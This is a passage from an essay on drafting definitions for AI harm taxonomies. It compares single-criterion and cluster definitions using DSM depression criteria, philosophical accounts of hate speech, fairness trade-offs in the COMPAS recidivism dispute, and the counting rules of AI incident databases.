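The core requirement has to be a separate clause, because no set of weights can reproduce it. Suppose each core symptom has weight *c* and each of the others has weight 1. One core symptom plus four others must qualify, and seven others without a core symptom must not, so *c* has to be more than 3. But two core symptoms plus two others would then score more than one core symptom plus four others, so a patient with only four symptoms would qualify.

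The wording of this clause affects how many symptom combinations qualify. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, a paper on the validity of such diagnoses, describes the rule as requiring both core symptoms, which would admit only 99 combinations.

The rule's advantage is that a patient who sleeps and eats normally, or who feels no guilt, can still get a diagnosis. Doctors can also explain a decision by pointing to the symptoms they counted. Its drawback is that people with the same diagnosis may have very little in common. *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* notes that two patients may share only one of the nine symptoms.

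Two patients who meet the criteria for major depression may have no symptom in common. Suppose one has depressed mood, poor appetite, fatigue, guilt and insomnia. The other has lost interest in everything, moves slowly, cannot concentrate, thinks about death and sleeps twelve hours a night. The only criterion they both meet is the one for sleep, which the first meets by sleeping too little and the second by sleeping too much.

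Three of the nine items cover opposites like this. Counting each direction separately raises the number of combinations from 227 to 945, which is consistent with the roughly 1,000 given in *Depression sum-scores don't add up*. Splitting every item into all its parts gives 16,400 combinations, according to *Transdiagnostic Approaches*, and the more complex criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder allow 636,120.

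*Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* reports that 3,703 patients with depression had 1,030 different symptom profiles, and that only 1.8% of the patients had the most common one. According to the paper, this variety is responsible for much of the field's lack of progress, including the failure to find genes reliably associated with the diagnosis. A harm category could have the same problem. If "bias" covers slurs, salary advice and speech recognition errors, an engineer who sees the total rise will know little about what to fix.

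The cut-off is another drawback. A patient with four severe symptoms does not qualify, while one with five milder symptoms may. *Boundaries of Major Depression* (1998) examined where the syndrome ends, found mostly continuous relationships, and concluded that the diagnosis may be "a diagnostic convention imposed on a continuum".

Researchers also propose changing thresholds. The DSM has a label for depressed patients who also have symptoms of mania, and it requires at least three of those symptoms. Studies have generally found that few patients qualify, so Zimmerman and Mackin (2026), in *How Many Criteria Should Be Required to Define the DSM-5 Mixed Features*, examined the effect of lowering the threshold to two. To conclude that a threshold is too high, researchers need some reason beyond a low count to think that the patients it excludes belong with those it includes, such as a similar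 course of illness or response to treatment.

Separate thresholds can also leave gaps between categories. In *Poor Separation of Clinical Symptom Profiles by DSM-5 Disorder Criteria*, 58.7% of people with five or more symptoms met the criteria for none of ten disorders. One likely reason is that their symptoms were spread over several lists. Similarly, a chatbot reply that is somewhat hateful, somewhat threatening and somewhat sexual could fall just below the threshold of every category in a harm taxonomy.

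### Hate speech

AILuminate defines hate by a single criterion, whether a response demeans or dehumanizes people because of a sensitive characteristic. The philosopher Alexander Brown doubts that any single criterion could match ordinary usage. In his two-part article *What Is Hate Speech?* (2017), he argues that hate speech is a family resemblance concept, like Wittgenstein's "game".

American legal scholars coined the term "hate speech" in the late 1980s, mainly for racist insults. Mari Matsuda, one of the first to use it, gave examples and treated anti-gay speech as similar. People have since extended the term in many directions. Brown finds five broad types: slurs and insults, claims that a group is morally inferior, defamation of a group, negative stereotypes, and speech that incites or justifies hatred, discrimination or violence. Hate speech can be addressed to its targets or only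 be about them, and some of it, such as a burning cross, contains no words.

In the first part of the article, Brown argues against what he calls the "myth of hate", the assumption that hate speech necessarily involves hatred. He gives four apparent counterexamples. A preacher tells women entering a lesbian bar that they are sinners and will go to hell, perhaps out of religious conviction or disgust. A scientist publishes a paper stating that African Americans tend to have lower IQs than white Americans. Some people insult disabled people out of contempt. A group of husbands who don't hate their wives agree that a woman's place is in the home.

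In *The Expression of Hate in Hate Speech* (2022), Marques defends the criterion that Brown rejects. She argues that speech can express an emotion the speaker does not feel. In her view, hate speech presupposes that hatred of a group is *fitting*, meaning that the group deserves it, and listeners who do not challenge this may come to share the attitude. This version of the criterion suits chatbots, since a rater can judge whether a reply presents a group as deserving hatred without asking what the chatbot feels.

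Marques argues that the preacher does express hatred, because his disgust, contempt and anger are components of it. In her view, the insults to disabled people may express hatred or may be merely derogatory, and the scientist's sentence may belong in a separate category of discriminatory speech. She doubts that the husbands' conversation is hate speech.

Her reply to the preacher case is convincing, but her treatment of the scientist and the husbands mostly shows the criterion's drawback. She keeps the criterion by moving disputed cases out of the category. Brown could instead keep them in by adding another branch to the family. Neither can settle the matter without deciding whose usage counts, and ordinary speakers may well disagree about the husbands.

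Brown says both that "hate speech" is a family resemblance concept and that it is systematically ambiguous, with more than one meaning. This is a difficulty for his position because the two claims lead to different ways of drafting a definition. The drafter should split an ambiguous term into several categories, whereas one category with a threshold may be enough for a cluster concept.

A draft threshold rule shows what happens to the four cases. Suppose a reply must concern people identified by a characteristic such as race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability, and must also score at least 3 points:

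- 3 points for calling for hatred, discrimination or violence, or justifying it;
- 2 points for a slur or a direct insult;
- 2 points for claiming that the group is inferior;
- 1 point for a negative stereotype;
- 1 point for addressing a member of the group.

| Brown's case | Marques's view | Points under the draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| The preacher | Expresses hatred | 3: inferiority and direct address |
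| The scientist | Perhaps discriminatory speech instead | 1 for the stereotype, or 3 if "lower IQ" also claims inferiority |
| Insults to disabled people | Hatred, or only derogation | 4: insult and inferiority |
| The husbands | Sexist, but not clearly hate speech | 1 for the stereotype, or 3 if "the man is in charge" also claims inferiority |

The rule narrows the disagreement about the scientist and the husbands to whether particular words claim inferiority, which the drafter can settle in the guidelines. The table also shows how sensitive the result is to the threshold. Raising it to 4 would exclude the preacher, but it would also exclude a bare call for violence unless the drafter raised the weight for such calls too.

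### Legal certainty

In *Kritika Brownovej koncepcie nenávistného prejavu* ("A Critique of Brown's Concept of Hate Speech"), the Slovak philosopher Marian Kuna (2020) accepts Brown's analysis of the everyday term "hate speech" but objects to its use in law. Kuna appeals to the principle that there is no crime without a clearly worded law. People must be able to tell in advance what the state will punish, especially when the punishment restricts their freedom of speech.

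Brown already accepts that specific offences, such as incitement to hatred, need clear boundaries. He defends a family resemblance concept only as an umbrella term, for instance in international human rights documents. Kuna replies that a flexible umbrella term could still make criminal law less predictable, because the European Court of Human Rights influences national criminal law and critics already find its decisions on hate speech inconsistent. He adds that an overbroad everyday concept can do damage without any prosecution, when online platforms or universities use it to restrict what people say.

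Kuna is right about an open-ended family of cases, where nobody can know which new resemblance a court will accept next. His objection applies much less to a threshold rule with a published list of features. If the features are clear, a person who reads "at least three of these four" can predict the verdict, which may be harder to do with a single criterion such as "demeaning". A developer whose filter blocks users' messages owes them some of the same certainty, although the consequences are milder than prison.

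### A long disjunction

This defence invites the objection that a cluster with fixed features, weights and threshold seems to be just an exact definition written another way. "At least three of A, B, C and D" means the same as "ABC, or ABD, or ACD, or BCD". The depression rule can likewise be written as a list of 105 sets of five symptoms, each containing at least one core symptom. A patient qualifies if and only if she has every symptom in at least one of these sets.

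Longworth and Scarantino accept this and think it an improvement. Gaut held, in *The Cluster Account of Art Defended* (2005), that art is a cluster concept and therefore cannot be defined. They reply that art can be defined by a list of alternatives, each a set of jointly sufficient features with none redundant. They allow some vagueness about which alternatives belong on the list. Their form of definition also lets a feature appear in every alternative, which Gaut's third condition rules out.

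Brown resists the same move for hate speech. He says that people who ask for a definition want a single, simple quality, which a long disjunction doesn't supply. He also doubts that anyone could complete the list in advance, because speakers keep applying the term to new cases. His doubt is reasonable for everyday language, but a taxonomy writer can publish a finite list, apply it for a year and then issue a new version. The objection is therefore correct but matters little, because the members of an exactly defined cluster still don't have to share any single listed feature.

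A written list of combinations can also express rules that no weighted sum can. Suppose a reply counts as hateful if it aims a slur at the user, or if it states a stereotype and endorses it. A history lesson that quotes a slur and describes a stereotype should not count, and neither should a reply that addresses the user and endorses something harmless. In a weighted sum, the weights for addressing the user and using a slur must together reach the threshold, and so must the weights for stating a stereotype and endorsing something. All four weights must therefore add up to at least twice the threshold. But the two harmless replies contain the same four features between them, and each must score below the threshold, so the four weights must also add up to less than twice the threshold. No set of weights can meet both conditions, so here the drafter should write out the combinations.

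### Choosing the features and weights

Resemblance alone excludes nothing, because any two things are alike in some way. Longworth and Scarantino report Noël Carroll's observation that an alien carburettor resembles Rodin's *Gates of Hell* at least in being a material object. Likewise, every sentence resembles hate speech in being speech. Brown answers that people learn from clear examples which similarities matter, and that other speakers correct their mistakes. That may explain how a community keeps its usage consistent, but a new rater or an AI judge needs the relevant similarities written down.

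Gaut's list of features meets this need, but Aaron Meskin pointed out another problem. If "made on a Thursday" is added to the ten properties of art, the list still satisfies all four of Gaut's conditions. An object with all eleven properties is art, smaller sets are still enough, and being made on a Thursday is not necessary. The conditions therefore allow features that have nothing to do with art.

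Longworth and Scarantino require every feature to make a difference somewhere. Some set of features must be enough for a case to qualify when the feature is included, but not when it is removed. The test is easy to apply to a threshold rule, and it can catch features that look relevant but never change a verdict. Suppose three features each have a weight of 2 and the threshold is 4. Adding "sarcastic tone" with a weight of 1 changes no verdict, because a case with one of the original features rises only from 2 to 3, and a case with two already qualifies.

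A feature can pass the test and still be irrelevant. For example, "made on a Thursday" would change many verdicts if it had a weight of 2. A drafter can borrow an existing list of features, such as the five axes OpenAI uses to measure political bias, or have a language model write one, but still has to show that each feature belongs. For a taxonomy that follows ordinary usage, this means finding pairs of cases that differ only in that feature and checking that people judge them differently.

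Features that tend to occur together can count one problem several times. A patient who cannot sleep will probably be tired and find it hard to concentrate, so one problem can supply three of the five symptoms needed to diagnose major depression. In a hate category, "uses a slur", "is insulting" and "is disrespectful" would count the same word three times. The drafter can merge such features or cap their combined points.

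Equal weights are simple, but they are still a choice. In the depression rule, thoughts of suicide count for no more than a poor appetite. A drafter who wants unequal weights can ask the people whose usage the definition follows to judge a sample of cases, then find the weights that best reproduce their judgments. Varying the weights slightly is also a useful test. If many cases are then classified differently, the category depends on more precise weights than anyone can justify.

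### Purposes or real clusters

A drafter with a good list of features still has to decide where the boundary goes. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zack Davis have disagreed about what could justify that decision. Both draw on posts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, published in 2008. In "The Cluster Structure of Thingspace", Yudkowsky imagines every object as a point in a space with one dimension for each property. Similar things lie close together in clusters, and a word such as "bird" labels a cluster. Robins are near the middle of the bird cluster and penguins are at its edge.

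"Disguised Queries" describes a factory that sorts blue, egg-shaped "bleggs" from red, cube-shaped "rubes". Most bleggs contain vanadium and most rubes contain palladium. If a blue egg turns out to contain palladium, it is pointless to ask whether it is really a blegg until one knows what the answer is for. A factory that wants vanadium, for example, should put the egg with the rubes.

Alexander argues in "The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories" (2014) that category boundaries serve purposes and are not true or false in themselves. He imagines King Solomon's officials classing whales with fish because hunting either requires boats. A biologist who classes whales with mammals has a different purpose, but hasn't shown that Solomon is wrong. Alexander argues on the same grounds for classifying transgender people by the gender they identify with, because doing so helps them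 a great deal and has few drawbacks.

Davis replies in "Where to Draw the Boundaries?" (2019) that a category should help people predict what they have not observed. Someone who hears that an animal is a mammal can infer that it has lungs and feeds its young on milk. Davis accepts that people's purposes determine which properties they care about, but argues that for a given set of purposes, some boundaries support better predictions than others. Drawing a boundary for another reason, such as the label's pleasant effects, makes listeners' predictions worse.

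Solomon's category of fish is good by Davis's standard too, since it lets Solomon's officials predict where to send the boats. Alexander and Davis disagree only about whether the effects of the label itself can justify moving a boundary. Alexander thinks they can, while Davis considers this a way of misleading people.

Davis's argument is stronger for a harm taxonomy that reports how AI systems behave. The label has large effects on the developer, who gains from a low count, and a critic may gain from a high one. If either can move the boundary for that gain, readers learn little about the chatbot from the total. The taxonomy's purpose should instead determine what the category has to predict. Brown reports that YouTube, where people post videos for anyone to watch, defined hate speech as promoting violence or hatred, while Facebook, where users can message each other, also banned direct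 attacks on people. Each definition suits the harm likely on that service.

But Davis's standard does not always supply a cut-off. If depression is a continuum, there is no natural gap between four symptoms and five, and psychiatrists have to weigh the harm of missing a patient against the harm of treating somebody who would have recovered anyway. Hateful replies may form a continuum too. A filter that sends doubtful replies to a human reviewer can use a lower threshold than one that deletes them. Alexander has this kind of purpose in mind, and choosing a threshold to suit it misleads nobody if the developer publishes the threshold and the reason for it.

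### When to require a core feature

Gaut's third condition is that no single property is necessary for something to be art, but Helliwell (2024) points out in *AI and the Cluster Account of Art* that he makes one exception: every artwork must be the product of an action. Gaut considered this a very thin requirement, since chairs and angry words also meet it. It is more restrictive for AI-made images, which can be beautiful, complex and original but would still not be art if no action of the right kind produced them. Helliwell argues that AI art can count as art on Gaut's account, but she has to address this requirement separately from the ten properties. A core feature that excludes nothing when a drafter adopts it may determine whether later cases qualify.

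A core feature is worth adding when the other features are common outside the category. Fatigue, poor sleep and weight loss also occur in many physical illnesses, and the core-symptom requirement stops a patient from qualifying on those symptoms alone. Insults and threats also occur in ordinary quarrels. Without a requirement that the abuse concern a characteristic such as race or religion, a reply that abuses the user for supporting a particular football team might score enough points to count as hate. Nearly all of Brown's examples meet this requirement, although he treats the list of characteristics as open. His family of cases therefore looks more like a cluster with a core than a pure cluster.

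The case for a core feature is also stronger when a wrong inclusion would do serious harm, as in criminal law or automatic blocking. But the drafter should first check whether some of the clearest cases would still belong without the feature. Requiring the speaker to feel hatred fails this test, because a paid propagandist who feels nothing can still produce hate speech. Requiring the target to be a disadvantaged group also fails. Marques notes that the Tutsis of Rwanda had long held more power and status than the Hutus, and that any theory of hate speech must cover the propaganda that preceded the genocide of the Tutsis.

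If no single feature passes, the drafter can require at least one of two features, as the depression rule does. For example, a hate category that required an explicit mention of a group would miss replies that use a code word for the group. Requiring either an explicit mention or a term that readers recognise as standing for the group would include those replies and still exclude the football fan.

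## Counting the cases under each definition

A drafter can't reliably tell from the wording of two definitions of bias whether they will count the same number of cases or very different numbers. The drafter can find out by applying each definition to the same list of cases and checking which ones it includes.

The eight cases below are invented. Five letters stand for features that definitions of bias often mention:

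- G: the system's behaviour differs by group;
- U: the difference is unfavourable to the group;
- S: the behaviour is systematic;
- J: the behaviour lacks a justification;
- C: the behaviour has consequences, such as costing somebody money, a job or a service.

| Case | G | U | S | J | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A hiring screener rejects equally qualified women | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
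| 2. An image generator draws nearly all "chief executives" as men | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 3. A chatbot uses a slur once | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| 4. A speech recogniser makes more errors on one dialect | yes | yes | yes | disputed | yes |
| 5. An insurer's program accurately charges one age group more | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| 6. A program overestimates house prices for everyone | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
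| 7. A chatbot gives accurate disease rates by group | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| 8. A chatbot gives shorter answers to non-native writers | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |

Accuracy counts as a justification here, so the insurance prices and the disease rates don't have J. Nothing justifies the error in the house prices, but it affects every group alike.

The next table applies three single-criterion definitions and three cluster definitions. The speech recogniser is counted as not having J, except in the last column, which shows the count if it does.

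| Definition | Cases included | Count | Count if case 4 has J |
|---|---|---|---|
| G and S | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 6 | 6 |
| G, U and J | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 4 | 5 |
| All five | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Any three | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Any four | 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 5 | 5 |
| G plus any two others | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | 6 | 6 |

Only the hiring screener is biased under all six definitions. "G and S" is close to the ISO wording, "systematic difference in treatment", and is the only one of the six that counts accurate disease rates as bias. Under "G, U and J", which is closer to the moral sense, the disease rates, the insurance prices and the speech recogniser no longer count as bias, but the slur does.

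"Any three" is the only definition that includes the house prices, which few people would call biased in the moral sense. Raising the threshold to four excludes them, but also the slur. Making G a core feature excludes the house prices and keeps the slur, so it is the better change if the drafter wants single remarks to count.

There is good reason to count a single incident in a taxonomy that follows British law. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for civil servants, gives the example of an employer who makes a racist remark in front of an employee from the group concerned. The workbook classes this as discriminatory harassment, and the remark does not have to be part of a pattern.

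"G and S" and "G plus any two others" both give a count of six, but they differ on two cases. "G and S" includes the disease rates and excludes the slur, while "G plus any two others" does the reverse. The totals are equal because each kind of case appears once. If an evaluator's log contained 40 answers like the disease rates and 10 like the slur, with the other cases unchanged, the total under "G and S" would be 30 higher than under the other definition. A developer who publishes a bias count should therefore also publish how its definition classifies a few standard cases.

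*Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) gives yet another set of cases, because it counts a model as biased if it has either of two disparities. A model has an *outcome disparity* if its predictions for a group depart from an ideal distribution, which the researcher has to specify. It has an *error disparity* if it makes larger errors for some people than for others, depending on an attribute such as age or race.

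The speech recogniser has an error disparity. The hiring screener has an outcome disparity if the ideal is equal treatment of equally qualified applicants, the executive images if it is a more even mix of men and women, and the short answers if it is answers of equal length. The slur is not a prediction, so it has neither kind of disparity. The count is four, the same as for "G, U and J", but it includes the speech recogniser instead of the slur.

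The choice of ideal distribution matters most for the executive images. If the ideal were the real proportion of men among chief executives, a generator that reproduced that proportion would not count as biased, but one that exaggerated it would. Shah and colleagues describe such exaggeration in image captioning. In one data set, 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mentioned women, and models trained on it predicted women 63% of the time.

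Their description requires the disparity to vary with a human attribute, but their formula for outcome disparity requires only that predictions for a group differ from the ideal. In the house price example, overestimating every group's prices by the same amount would satisfy the formula but not the description.

### One disputed feature

In the first table, the speech recogniser and the insurance prices have the same four undisputed features. A definition that uses only the table's features cannot separate the two cases until someone decides whether the recogniser's errors have a justification.

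The developer might say that few recordings of the dialect were available. A critic could reply that the developer chose which recordings to collect. Shah and colleagues describe a similar problem in programs that label parts of speech. Developers trained many of them on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, and those programs work best on the language of middle-aged white men, who wrote most of the articles. The training data explains the errors, but whether it justifies them depends on what one thinks developers owe their users.

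If we count the recogniser as having J, all three cluster counts stay the same, because it already has enough features to qualify. The count for "G, U and J" rises from four to five, and the count for "all five" doubles.

Threshold rules are not always this stable. The slur has exactly three features, so it no longer meets "any three" for anyone who rejects one of them. The table marks no consequences (C) for the short answers, but a non-native writer who needed the missing detail to apply for a visa would probably disagree. If both the short answers and the executive images had consequences, the count for "all five" would rise by two. Before publishing a total, the drafter can change each disputed entry in turn and report the range of totals.

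### When exact tests conflict

People may still have to argue about justification after measuring a classifier's errors. A classifier has several error rates, and a test based on one can conflict with a test based on another even if everybody accepts the data.

Suppose a program labels people as high-risk or low-risk for committing another crime. Four proportions describe its results for a group:

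- the *base rate*, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend;
- the *positive predictive value*, PPV, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend;
- the *true positive rate*, TPR, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels high-risk;
- the *false positive rate*, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high-risk.

*Predictive parity* requires the PPV to be the same for every group, so that a high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in each. *Error rate balance* requires the TPR and the FPR to be the same for every group, so that people who behave alike face the same chance of a wrong label. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that an imperfect program cannot satisfy both if the groups' base rates differ.

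The proof needs only some counting. In a group of *n* people, *pn* reoffend, and the program correctly labels TPR × *pn* of them high-risk. Correct labels make up a share PPV of all the high-risk labels, so there are TPR × *pn* / PPV high-risk labels altogether. The wrong ones number TPR × *pn* × (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*n* people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

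If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, the first factor makes their false positive rates differ, unless the program's high-risk labels are never wrong or it catches no reoffenders.

Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV and a TPR of 0.7 for both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 350 | 210 |
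| Wrong high-risk labels | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

The program is unbiased under predictive parity but biased under error rate balance, because among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to get a high-risk label.

Each repair makes another measure worse. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 13% while keeping its PPV at 0.7 would reduce its TPR from 70% to 30%, so the program would miss 350 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 150. Giving group B the same error rates as group A would reduce group B's PPV to 50%, because the program would label 210 people in that group correctly and 210 wrongly.

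Chouldechova suggests that letting the PPV differ may be the best option, at least in some cases, and that this could be done by using a different cutoff for each group. The error rates would become more equal, but someone who defines bias as disparate treatment could object to the separate cutoffs more strongly than to the original gap.

Giving people probabilities instead of labels does not avoid the conflict. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They start from *calibration*, which requires that of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.6, 60% reoffend. The average score in a group then equals its base rate. If *x* is the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* that of people who do,

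(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*.

Balance requires both groups to have the same *x* and the same *y*. But each base rate gives a different line, and the lines meet only at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where every prediction is perfect.

### COMPAS

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a risk-assessment program used in American courts that gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) classifies scores of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending, with exceptions such as traffic tickets.

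Their sample for comparing errors contained 7,214 defendants, including 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants. The figures come from ProPublica's counts:

| Test | Proportion compared | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | New arrests among higher-risk defendants | 63% | 59% |
| Error rate balance | Higher-risk labels among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
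| Error rate balance | Low-risk labels among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Statistical parity | Higher-risk labels among all defendants | 59% | 35% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. It called the difference in errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at the cutoff ProPublica had used and at higher ones, but found that it failed error rate balance across the range of cutoffs.

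The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" but biased from a defendant's. A judge who sees the label wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, which the PPV measures. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being wrongly labeled, which is the false positive rate.

The share of people with no new arrest who were labeled higher risk is easy to confuse with the share of people labeled higher risk who had no new arrest. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45% of black "higher risk" defendants "were misclassified", compared with 23% of white ones, but those percentages are the first measure. Among defendants with higher-risk labels, 805 of 2,174 black defendants (37%) and 349 of 854 white defendants (41%) had no new arrest. By this second measure, the labels were wrong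 slightly more often for white defendants.

The false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and Chouldechova's identity also lets us split this ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates, 51% compared with 39%, contributes a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also caught a larger share of the black reoffenders, which contributes a factor of 1.38. The slightly higher PPV for black defendants contributes a factor of 0.85, which narrows the gap. This fits Northpointe's explanation, since applying the same cutoff to a group with higher scores will catch more of its reoffenders and wrongly label more of its non-reoffenders.

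The gap can cause harm even when it has an explanation. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives higher-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the maximum is 12 months in jail and the minimum is none, then with ProPublica's false positive rates, among defendants who would not be arrested again, black defendants would spend an average of 2.6 months longer in jail than white defendants. If a high-risk label led to treatment or job training instead, the same gap would give more black defendants access to help.

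Criminal history accounts for only part of the difference. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. The odds were still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

ProPublica also mistakenly kept some reoffenders whom it had not followed for two full years, while dropping non-reoffenders in the same position. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the predictive values but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, because those are calculated separately among non-reoffenders and reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the predictive values that favour Northpointe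 need to be used with more care.

The base rates are also open to question because they record arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people in the "no new arrest" group had probably reoffended. Edenberg and Wood argue that black men are more likely to be rearrested because police patrol their neighbourhoods more heavily and profile them by race. If so, the real difference in reoffending is smaller than the difference in arrests, and Northpointe's explanation relies on a gap that is partly a result of the unequal policing its critics object to.

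In the eight-case table, COMPAS has G, U, S and C, and J is disputed, as it is for the speech recogniser. Northpointe says the base rates justify the gap, and critics disagree. Chouldechova's proof can't settle the dispute, because it shows only that no adjustment will satisfy both tests.

Counting the cases rules out some definitions. If a system is biased when it fails *any* of these tests, every imperfect classifier is biased wherever base rates differ. If it has to fail *all* of them, COMPAS is unbiased. If it has to fail two out of three, the result depends on whether false positives and false negatives count as separate tests. It is better to choose a test for each use and give the reason. For example, where a high-risk label can lead to jail, the false positive rate should be among the tests, because it measures how often people who would not reoffend get that label.

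### What counts as an incident

A classifier's error rates are calculated from everyone it has scored, whereas an incident database contains only the events that someone reported and an editor or program accepted. The number of incidents in the database depends heavily on whether an event must already have caused harm to count.

The AI Incident Database, the public collection that MIT's tracker also uses, covers "harms or near harms realized in the real world". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied a narrower definition to some of the database's entries. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* gives this definition with the results. It has four elements: an AI system, a harm event or "harm issue", a person or other entity affected by it, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. All four are necessary, so the definition is a single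 criterion with several parts.

CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and has since stopped. Two annotators classified each incident independently. The charts give counts for all annotated incidents and for those that met the definition:

| | All annotated incidents | Incidents meeting CSET's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Differential treatment by race | 43 | 37 |
| Differential treatment by sex | 21 | 18 |
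| Differential treatment by religion | 11 | 11 |
| Differential treatment by sexual orientation or gender identity | 11 | 7 |
| Information and communication sector | 82 | 59 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Education | 15 | 6 |

The narrower definition reduces the totals and changes how the sectors compare. Education and law enforcement have almost the same number of incidents in the first column, but law enforcement has more than twice as many in the second. Someone deciding which sector to regulate first could reach a different conclusion from each column. The incidents are not a random sample, though, as Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, so neither column shows how common these harms are.

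An incident is excluded if it lacks any of the four elements, so the difference between the columns reflects more than realised harm. A "harm issue" can also satisfy the second element. CSET's framework separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur, so a user can count only actual harm.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives actual and potential harm different names. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI *incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to at least one of four kinds of harm:

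- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. If the hiring screener rejected real applicants because they were women, that would probably be an incident under the rights clause. If the company found the problem in testing and never used the screener, the problem would be a hazard. The OECD also accepts harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly", whereas CSET requires a direct link.

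In mid-September 2026, the OECD's *AIM*, its automated monitor of news reports, listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards. The AI Incident Database had reached number 1,618 by the end of July, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). The OECD's total is more than ten times as large, partly because it includes hazards and partly because software searches the world's news for it every day, while editors build the AI Incident Database from submissions and their own research.

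Including hazards as well as incidents doubled the monitor's count for 1 to 16 September, from eight entries to sixteen. The incidents included two fatal crashes of Tesla cars, recorded as one entry, and a romance scam with more than 20,000 victims. The hazards included a warning from the head of an Australian bank that AI might lead to large job cuts, and a public disagreement about whether AI could cause the price of Bitcoin to crash. This is a small sample, and the proportion of hazards may differ over a longer period.

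"Could plausibly lead to" is a broad phrase, and a language model applies it. The model labels the event and then each of its news articles, and if the labels differ, the event takes the most common label among the articles. In the OECD's example, an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labeled hazards. The label can therefore depend on how journalists wrote about the event. A stricter rule might count a hazard only when a particular system had already behaved dangerously, which would exclude the bank chief's warning but keep the hiring screener that failed its test.

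CSET defines intangible harm as harm that nobody can directly observe or that has no material or physical effect, and notes that data on tangible harm are more consistent. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* describes psychological harm as harder to quantify. But a database that left out intangible harm would miss many cases of bias. Of the eight cases in the table, it would probably exclude the executive images, the slur and the short answers, because nobody loses money, a job or a service in any of them.

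MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds three categories of harm to CSET's ten: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or beliefs) and child sexual exploitation. Its lowest severity level, "Negligible", also includes incidents with no reported harm of the kind in question. A count of psychological harms has to exclude that level, or it will include incidents with no reported psychological harm.

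Trends are hard to read even within one database. The security firm RockCyber, citing the 2026 AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Some of that increase may reflect more reporting or more editorial work. Atherton says he searched for older local reports about Kosovo after noticing AI-generated videos around an election there. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, and Atherton warns against treating such clusters as evidence of how often harms occur. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention.

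Atherton's summary of those 148 incidents has no separate heading for bias. It puts wrongful arrests based on facial recognition under public-sector power and civil rights, and secret scoring of job applicants under economic harms. To count bias cases, a drafter would have to reread the incidents, apply a definition to each, and decide what counts as one case. The database has one entry for the messaging service Discord, whose automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and one for a delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter.

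## Testing the definition with human raters

The list of eight cases already showed which features each one had. With real chatbot replies, somebody has to decide whether each one contains an insult, a stereotype or an unjustified difference in treatment, and two people who read the same definition may decide differently. Before relying on a count, the drafter gives several raters the definition and a sample of replies, then compares their labels. How to interpret the comparison depends on which question the raters were answering.

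### Following a rule or giving an opinion

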